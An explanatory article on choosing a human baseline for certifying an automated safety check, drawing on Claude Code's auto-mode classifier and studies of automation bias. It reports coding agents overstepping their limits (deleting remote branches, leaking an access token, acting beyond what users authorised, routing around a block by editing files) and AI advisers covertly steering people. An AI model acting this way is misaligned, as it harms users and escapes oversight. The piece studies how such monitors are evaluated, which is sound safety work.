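# Choosing the human baseline for certifying an automated safety check

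## What the check replaces and what it can be measured against

An automated check is software that allows or blocks a proposed action in place of a human approver. Before an organisation hands approvals to such software, someone usually has to certify that it is good enough, and the verdict depends heavily on what it is compared with. A check that stops 89 dangerous actions out of 100 does far better than an approver who stops 14 and somewhat worse than one who stops 95. Those two approvers may work in the same office, or may even be the same person at different times in a long day. Choosing a human baseline means deciding which of these levels of performance the check has to match.

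Coding agents are a well-documented case. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can also run commands, edit files and send data over the network. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, at first asked the user for permission before most such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the kind of behavior the company wants approvals to prevent. One of its agents misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations, which restructure stored data, on a live database.

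As people answer more and more of these prompts, they pay less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of prompts, but this is weak evidence of fatigue because most requests are harmless, and a perfectly attentive approver would also accept nearly all of them. Stronger evidence is that many people switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

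Anthropic's auto mode replaces the prompts with a classifier, a language model that labels each action as allowed or blocked. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would reach outside the sandbox, the closed-off area in which Codex works freely.

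### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first checks its allow rules, which let through read-only tools, such as file reading and code search, and specific commands the user has approved in advance. When it enters auto mode, it suspends very broad rules, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would let the commands most capable of doing damage bypass the classifier. Edits to ordinary files inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Anthropic reasons that a person can review these edits later because version control records them.

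Everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands, web requests, and changes outside the project folder. A fast filter first answers yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, more slowly and with step-by-step reasoning, and the second result is final.

In the March design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier toward a bad decision, and remove the contents of files and web pages because an attacker might have planted instructions there. This filtering also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up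 or made it up.

The classifier then applies written rules in a fixed order, set out in Anthropic's configuration guide. Some prohibitions apply whatever the user has asked for, and the built-in one is against sending private data to outsiders. Others do not apply if a listed exception covers the action or the user has described that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

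When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return and a person decides. Anthropic warns that a narrow allow rule can admit a command with a destructive argument without sending it to the classifier, in which case neither the classifier nor a person reviews it. A certifier therefore has to decide early whether to test the classifier alone or the whole chain of rules around it, because only the whole chain replaces the human approver.

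### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

An invented example makes the vocabulary concrete. Suppose that 200,000 actions reach a candidate check every month, and that 100 of them are dangerous. All the figures are illustrative, though two of them, 14 catches for the typical approver and 89 for the check, follow the proportions in a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. The number of false alarms applies the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode in March. One month of the candidate check then looks like this:

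| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 89 (catches) | 800 (false alarms) | 889 |
| Allowed | 11 (misses) | 199,100 | 199,111 |
| Total | 100 | 199,900 | 200,000 |

The catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of dangerous actions that the check blocks, here 89 out of 100, or 89%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, here 11%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 800 out of 199,900, or 0.4%. Prevalence is the share of all reviewed actions that are dangerous, here 100 out of 200,000, or 0.05%.

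Because dangerous actions are rare, about nine in ten blocks are mistakes even at a low false-alarm rate, with only 89 of the 889 blocks stopping something dangerous. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure, because the candidate check sorts 99.6% of actions correctly, but a check that allowed everything would score 99.95%. The catch rate alone is also insufficient, since a check that blocked everything would catch all 100 dangerous actions and stop all work. The trade-off a check or a person makes between misses and false alarms is called the operating point, and two reviewers with the same catch rate may have very different ones.

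The table also depends on knowing which 100 actions were dangerous. The method used to decide this is the reference standard, which might be a panel of engineers or a record of what later went wrong. If the reference standard is poor, every rate in the table is unreliable.

### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls (single actions by the agent) from its employees' sessions, used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went past what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 attempts to steal data, many of them disguised, which the engineers generated.

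| Test set | Rate measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look is meant to remove false alarms, and it removes most of them. On the invented workload of 200,000 actions, the fast filter alone would block about 17,000 harmless actions a month, while the full system would block 800. But the second look also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped, so both miss rates in the table are higher for the full system than for the filter alone. A company willing to accept more interruptions could have chosen a different balance between false alarms and misses.

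Anthropic's engineers consider the 17% the most important figure. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or bundle of proposed code changes) as permission for something the user had never named. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix they tried did more harm than good.

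The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The missing actions may well be harder to catch.

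Ten days later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a miss rate depends on its test set. It reports the first independent evaluation of auto mode, which used 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open how far the agent might go or how much damage it might do. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions that followed. This was partly because the allow rules let edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and those edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones, and its false-alarm rate rose to 31.9%.

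Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the workload was so different. They describe Anthropic's 17% as a figure for production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions, so neither result is a miss rate for ordinary use. Their result does show that a check has no single miss rate, since auto mode missed 5.7% of one set of actions, 17% of another and 81% of a third. A human baseline also depends on which actions are reviewed, so comparing it with the check means little unless both faced the same actions or very similar ones.

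### Four things to compare with

Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". They called auto mode "a substantial improvement" for users who had been running with prompts switched off, but "arguably a regression" for those who had been approving every action carefully. They advised against using it as a straight substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. They had no measured miss rate for the careful users, so the second judgement rests on a presumption that those users miss fewer than 17%. That presumption seems reasonable, but it could be tested.

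Those two groups of users correspond to two of the four standards that a certifier might apply. The no-check baseline is the result when nothing is reviewed, for instance because users have switched prompts off. In the example, all 100 dangerous actions go through and there are no false alarms. Claude Code's actual bypass mode is slightly stricter, since Anthropic keeps a few safeguards in place, such as a prompt before a recognised command to delete the user's home directory. Any check that blocks even one dangerous action catches more than the no-check baseline, so beating it shows little more than that the check has some effect.

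The attentive expert is a qualified person with enough time, information and concentration. People picture roughly this when they hear that a human approves every action. In the example, this expert catches 95 of the 100 dangerous actions.

The typical approver baseline reflects how people review in ordinary work, including those who approve without reading. This approver catches 14. Anthropic adopted this comparison in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several plans after testing whether it was "as safe or safer than an average user" clicking through prompts. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic has therefore held auto mode to a low human standard for everyday work and a higher one where a mistake would be serious, which is defensible if everyone knows which standard applies to which action.

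A fixed floor is a minimum catch rate set without reference to how any person performs. Suppose the organisation in the example has worked out, from the harm it can bear, that no more than 2 dangerous actions a month may get through. If 100 arrive each month, the floor is a catch rate of 98%, which the expert would also miss.

The candidate check lets 11 dangerous actions through. Against the three standards that demand more than doing something, its illustrative results are:

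| Standard | Dangerous actions let through per month | Candidate check, with 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical approver | 86 | Passes |
| Attentive expert | 5 | Fails |
| Fixed floor | 2 at most | Fails |

If an organisation replaced its typical approvers with this check, 75 fewer dangerous actions would go through each month. If it replaced attentive experts instead, 6 more would go through. In either case, the organisation would exceed its own limit by 9.

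## Why people who approve machine output miss errors

The typical approver in the example lets 86 of 100 dangerous actions through. Researchers have found several separate causes for such errors, and a certifier should interpret the baseline differently depending on the cause. If approvers miss dangers because they are tired by the afternoon, they would score better in the morning. If they miss them because the prompt doesn't show what a command will do, a rested expert given the same prompt would miss them too.

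Each cause would leave its own trace in the records of who approved what, and when:

| Cause | What happens | Expected trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, omission | A person does nothing because the machine gave no warning | People working without the machine catch what its users miss |
| Automation bias, commission | A person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence | Decisions change when experimenters change the advice |
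| Complacency | A busy person stops checking a machine that is usually right | Misses rise with the number of other tasks |
| Vigilance decline | Attention fades during a long watch | Misses rise with time on duty and fall after a break |
| Rarity of danger | A person who seldom meets a danger stops expecting one | Misses rise and false alarms fall as prevalence drops |
| Habituation | A familiar warning no longer registers | Answers get faster with repetition, and a new-looking prompt slows them again |
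| Uninformative prompts | The request hides what the action will do | Extra reading time doesn't help, but extra information does |

Ordinary records rarely separate these causes, because by late afternoon an approver has been watching for hours, has answered a few hundred prompts and probably has other work waiting. Most of what is firmly known therefore comes from experiments that varied one condition at a time.

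### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid, and Skitka's NASA report on the same work, *Automation*, describes the task in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker, which happened 100 times. Half the students also had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to press.

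The aid gave no instruction on six events and the wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without instructions (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

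Excessive trust doesn't explain this very well. The students didn't check the gauges even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could fail and the gauges never did. They also underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right when the aid was right, and about 6 fewer when it was wrong. At those rates, an aid that failed on a fifth of events would have given no net benefit. So a person with a reliable machine can outperform a person alone and still be bad at catching the machine's errors, which is what an approver is there to do.

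Professional radiologists make commission errors too, not just undergraduates in button-pressing experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong.

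*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases. The group that saw correct advice throughout scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group that saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

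### Divided attention, long watches and rare dangers

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of such experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because in both cases people direct their attention away from the information that would reveal the machine's mistake. Complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for that attention. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability varied. People seem to stop looking because of a steady record of success, which a good coding agent builds up.

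People tend to miss more errors the longer they watch, even when watching is their only task. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had observers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. This decline may matter less for people approving a coding agent's actions than for those monitoring radar or screening baggage, because few developers watch permission prompts for two hours without a break.

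A more troubling problem is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find a tool in pictures of jumbled objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the invented workload, one action in 2,000 is dangerous, which is twenty times rarer than one in a hundred. The results shouldn't be extrapolated that far, but there is no obvious reason why the miss rate would start to fall.

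People may miss more errors without becoming worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Suppose an approver forms an impression of how dangerous each action is, on a scale where harmless actions average 0 and dangerous ones average 3. Impressions are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and the approver blocks any action that seems more dangerous than some threshold.

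- With the threshold at 1.5, the approver misses 7% of dangerous actions and blocks 7% of harmless ones.
- With the threshold at 2.5, the approver misses 31% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.6% of harmless ones.

Raising the threshold this way cuts false alarms on the example's 199,900 harmless actions from about 13,400 a month to about 1,200. An approver who has almost never seen a dangerous action has good reason to raise it, and doing so would be roughly the right statistical response to rare events if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. The higher threshold is much harder to defend when a miss can mean a deleted database.

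The effect also appears in real clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added a set of mammograms to the routine work of a breast-imaging practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set as a test in which half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. A test with a high proportion of dangerous cases can therefore make human reviewers look much better than they are at work.

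### Familiar prompts and hidden consequences

People quickly pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Visual processing dropped sharply by the second time a person saw the same warning. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention longer.

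Many developers say they don't read an AI agent's permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people tend to underreport. One interviewee complained that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

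About three quarters (76.6%) of the same respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, as long as dangerous requests look dangerous. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment with 113 people in which the participants themselves approved most of the overreaching actions.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action. Nearly two thirds (64%) said they often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services, through which private data can also leave. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so they indicate what people skip and why, but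 don't measure how many dangers people miss.

People sometimes miss errors because the approval prompt tells them too little. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, including wiped drives, leaked credentials and flaws that had not yet caused harm. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports fell into both groups). Since people mostly report things that went wrong, these counts don't show how often approval fails overall.

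A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is inside that file. An ordinary build command can run a script hidden in a third-party component, which then copies the user's login key. In another example, Codex asked permission to run a dense line of shell script to replace one word in a file, and offered to stop asking about every later command of that type. Studying these prompts would not tell a developer how the commands would affect the files. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds changes back and shows them to the user for review, so that people judge what a command did instead of how it was worded.

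### When ignoring a warning is right

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) examined three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital and found that clinicians overrode 73% of these three types. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, so the high override rate is weaker evidence of alert fatigue than it first appears.

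Whether clinicians were right to dismiss an alert depended heavily on its type. They were right in 98% of the cases where they dismissed a warning about a duplicate drug, but in only 2% of those where they dismissed one about a patient's kidney function. Clinicians may have learned to dismiss the kidney alerts because the duplicate-drug alerts were mostly useless, though override rates alone cannot establish that.

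A person who overrode all 800 of the candidate check's monthly false alarms and none of its 89 catches would have a 90% override rate without making a mistake. High approval rates for agent actions, such as the 93% in Claude Code, could likewise reflect either sound decisions or missed errors. Somebody has to check the individual cases against a reference standard to tell which.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool read X-rays better than two thirds of the participating radiologists. Seeing the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. They had trouble knowing when to trust it. This is the reverse of automation bias, and it casts doubt on any simple rule about human deference.

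### Deference without a wrong answer

In October 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. The trial, reported by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested the usual assumption about experts who work with AI agents. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes that assumption as the agent writing the code and running the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

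The analysts used Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms of an invented cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

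The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been luck (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the four coin flips were correct for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

These figures measure deference and don't directly measure error. Both answers to each question were defensible, so even an analyst who went along with the agent all four times made no mistake. We can't infer from the trial how often the same people would have accepted a bad answer. Following an adviser does little harm when the options are about equally good, and many of the analysts had probably not formed a view, since the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions. But analysts who had already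 taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, which is harder to explain away.

Working with the agent also seems to have improved the analyses. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. As in the flight task, people who relied on the machine did better work overall but lost much of their independence from it.

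The analysts' explanations are the more worrying result for anyone who relies on a human signature. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Airline pilots in simulator experiments have similarly remembered seeing confirming signals that were never there. So an approver's account of having checked something, even if sincere, is weak evidence that they did.

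The trial has limits beyond the lack of wrong answers. It used one task with synthetic data, the analysts were new to the subject of farming, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The instruction to take sides was also artificial, though perhaps less so than it sounds, because the agent settled on the same set of options in 91% of test runs without any such instruction.

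Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues on the effects of bad AI advice. In everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend, 233 people chose among four options, one of which was designed to be the best. AI advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted people's preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. However, they were members of the public choosing for themselves, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

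### Whether expertise, training or accountability helps

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are subject to both complacency and automation bias, that practice does not eliminate complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Similarly, IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the analysts deferred. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

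Other studies find that expertise helps. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the advice was good and 46% when it was wrong. That 46% was still more than double the share for the least experienced radiologists. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined what the agent produced, even when this meant finishing less.

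These results may be compatible. Expertise probably protects people when it gives them their own way to judge the particular output and they have time to use it. A radiologist can see a tumour that the machine missed, and a good data scientist can spot an invalid calculation. Anthropic's analysts faced choices that contained no error for them to find. Being an excellent programmer doesn't help someone judge a script when the prompt hides what it will do.

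People who review code carefully are not reliably careful about approving an agent's actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write still often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, less often approved actions without close review for four of the seven types, including destructive commands.

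Warnings have often failed to stop people from approving machine errors. The students in the flight experiment knew that their aid could fail, and the Pakistani doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. A likelier explanation than knowledge of accidents making people reckless is that less cautious users run into more trouble and hear about more of it. However, the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

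Evidence is mixed on whether accountability helps people catch errors. When experimenters made professional pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, the pilots did not perform significantly better. Pilots who said they felt personally responsible did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel responsible and to check. An organisation therefore has little reason to expect that adding a signature to its approval form will make people catch more errors.

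## Measuring the approvers a check would replace

A certifier can't work out how many dangerous actions a particular group of approvers misses just from knowing why approvers miss them. Most organisations already have approval logs and staff reports of how carefully they read, but neither gives a catch rate.

In August 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts at 97%. Like the 93% from March, this figure alone is little help in judging how well approvers catch dangerous actions, because most requests are harmless. In the invented workload, approvers with a 97% approval rate would refuse 6,000 of the 200,000 requests, and those 6,000 could include all 100 dangerous actions or none. Even if approvers went from catching 14 dangerous actions a month to catching 95, they would refuse just 81 more requests, and the approval rate would fall by only 0.04 percentage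 points.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval. This suggests that people read some of what they approve. But a user may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

People's own accounts are not much better. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% of practitioners said they pay close attention to permissions. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with AI agents, without telling them that the study was about security. Although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive the risks of AI, only 8.6% noticed that an attacker had turned the agent against them, so confidence is a poor measure of how well people spot attacks. The researchers had hidden these attacks, for instance in a note inside a job applicant's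 CV, so the 8.6% figure doesn't show how many people would refuse a plainly dangerous command.

### Planting requests in ordinary work

A more direct method is to plant requests that look dangerous and count how many people refuse them:

1. Engineers write a set of requests that would be dangerous if they were real, and agree on each one in advance. They also write some that look alarming but would do no harm, such as deleting a folder of temporary build files.
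2. At a random point in a normal working session, the software shows one of these in place of the agent's real request. The planted command never runs, whatever the person answers.
3. Participants know that they are in a study of how people work with the agent, but nobody tells them which behavior it measures until it is over.
4. The software records each answer, how long the person took, and how many prompts that person had already answered. It does the same for ordinary requests.

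The answers give a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. The response times help separate people who misjudged a command from people who never read it, such as someone who approves three lines of shell script in half a second.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners in this way. Threat image projection adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more of the planted images also found more of the real items.

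It also overstates how much people catch. The screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted images. One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of them, and Buser and colleagues put the unrealistic share at about a third. A planted command that has nothing to do with the agent's current task would also look fake, so the engineers should write commands that fit the work people are doing.

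False alarms were hard to record. The airport's system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners stopped. Many of those bags contained no weapon but were correctly stopped for an oversized bottle or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Developers also refuse harmless commands for good reasons, such as preferring to do the job another way. A certifier could ask for a one-word reason with each refusal, or have the engineers review a sample of refusals afterwards.

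Choosing how often to plant a request is harder. Buser and colleagues found that telling stronger screeners from weaker ones with moderate reliability (0.7 on a scale where 1 means no random error) took about 100 planted images per screener. Reaching 0.9 took almost four times as many. But a certifier needs the catch rate of a group, which takes far fewer planted requests per person to measure.

One good reason to keep the number of planted targets low is that they change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained it. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A later experiment in the series suggested that this happened because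 the T now seemed more common, not because the students received feedback. The effect is useful to an airport that wants its screeners to do better, but it is a problem for anyone measuring how people perform when nobody is testing them.

Suppose 300 approvers handle the example's 200,000 monthly requests, or about 670 each. Planting one dangerous-looking request per approver a month would raise the total of such requests from 100 to 400, or from one in 2,000 to one in 500. Planting them at the airport's rate of 2.9% would add about 5,800, and the approvers would soon learn to expect them.

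Telling people their results also changes the rate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect which the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers found and fixed 10 of 36 of these defects in the first round and, after seeing how their work had performed, 18 of 35 in the second. These rates don't transfer to approvals, because finding and repairing a defect takes more work than refusing a command. A certifier should still withhold results until approvers have answered the last planted request.

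The timing of the measurement matters too. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. Measuring at random times avoids the problem.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 study used a version of this method. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

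The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many people, the sampling error in the human rate is only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about that rate has to concern the study's design.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction. If people refused 143 commands and auto mode allowed 6 of those, both caught the other 137, which leaves 110 that neither caught.

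| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A certifier can use these pairs to work out what the person would have added. If either a refusal or a block were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. In the invented workload, that difference would stop about 0.6 more dangerous actions a month. People would have to answer prompts for all 199,111 actions that the check lets through, or roughly 350,000 prompts for each extra catch.

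The testers were worst at catching the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 6 of those 116 commands, but would have refused about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked harmless to people. In practice, automation bias might make a second reviewer do even worse. An attentive expert might do far better, but the table provides no evidence about that.

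People also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. Their refusal rate was about 17% early on and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. At these rates, the example's typical approver would miss 83 of 100 dangerous actions early in a session and 95 later. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through faster from the start.

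### Limits of the 14% figure

The setting probably matters most. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a tester who noticed the command may have approved it anyway because nothing of value was at risk. The vendor recorded approvals but not whether testers had noticed the command. Developers working on their own code have more to lose and a better idea of which commands belong there, which would raise their catch rate. But they've also answered far more prompts over the months than anyone does in one paid session, and that habit would lower it. The two effects may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either one for permission prompts.

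It isn't quite clear who the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduced, calls them paid developers. A professional app tester may not know what a destructive shell command looks like. An organisation that employs experienced engineers would want to know how many of the 1,053 testers had similar experience.

Each tester saw one plainly dangerous command, which should be easier for both people and software to catch. Many real dangers are less obvious, such as overwriting shared code history, which would be fine if the user had asked for it. Auto mode did much worse on such cases in March, when it missed 17% of the overeager actions Anthropic had collected. The August result therefore supports a comparison only on obvious dangers. Anthropic also didn't publish how many different commands it used. If it used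 only a few, most of auto mode's 116 misses could come from one or two commands that it repeatedly failed to recognise.

The published account also gives no false-alarm rate for people, so their operating point is unknown. Testers who refused prompts at random 13.6% of the time would have earned the same score, though that probably isn't what happened. If they refused harmless prompts about as often as Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general (3% of the time), they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous prompt as a harmless one. But the testers' rate for harmless prompts is a guess here, and the vendor could have recorded it.

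Finally, Anthropic designed the prompt that the testers read, the check that outperformed them and the study that compared the two. Using an outside vendor makes the counting more trustworthy, but Anthropic still influenced the choice of commands and how the prompt presented them. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but pointed out that it still let 11% through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it had stopped attacks that use planted instructions.

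### Two experiments with higher catch rates

People did much better in an experiment run the same month. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

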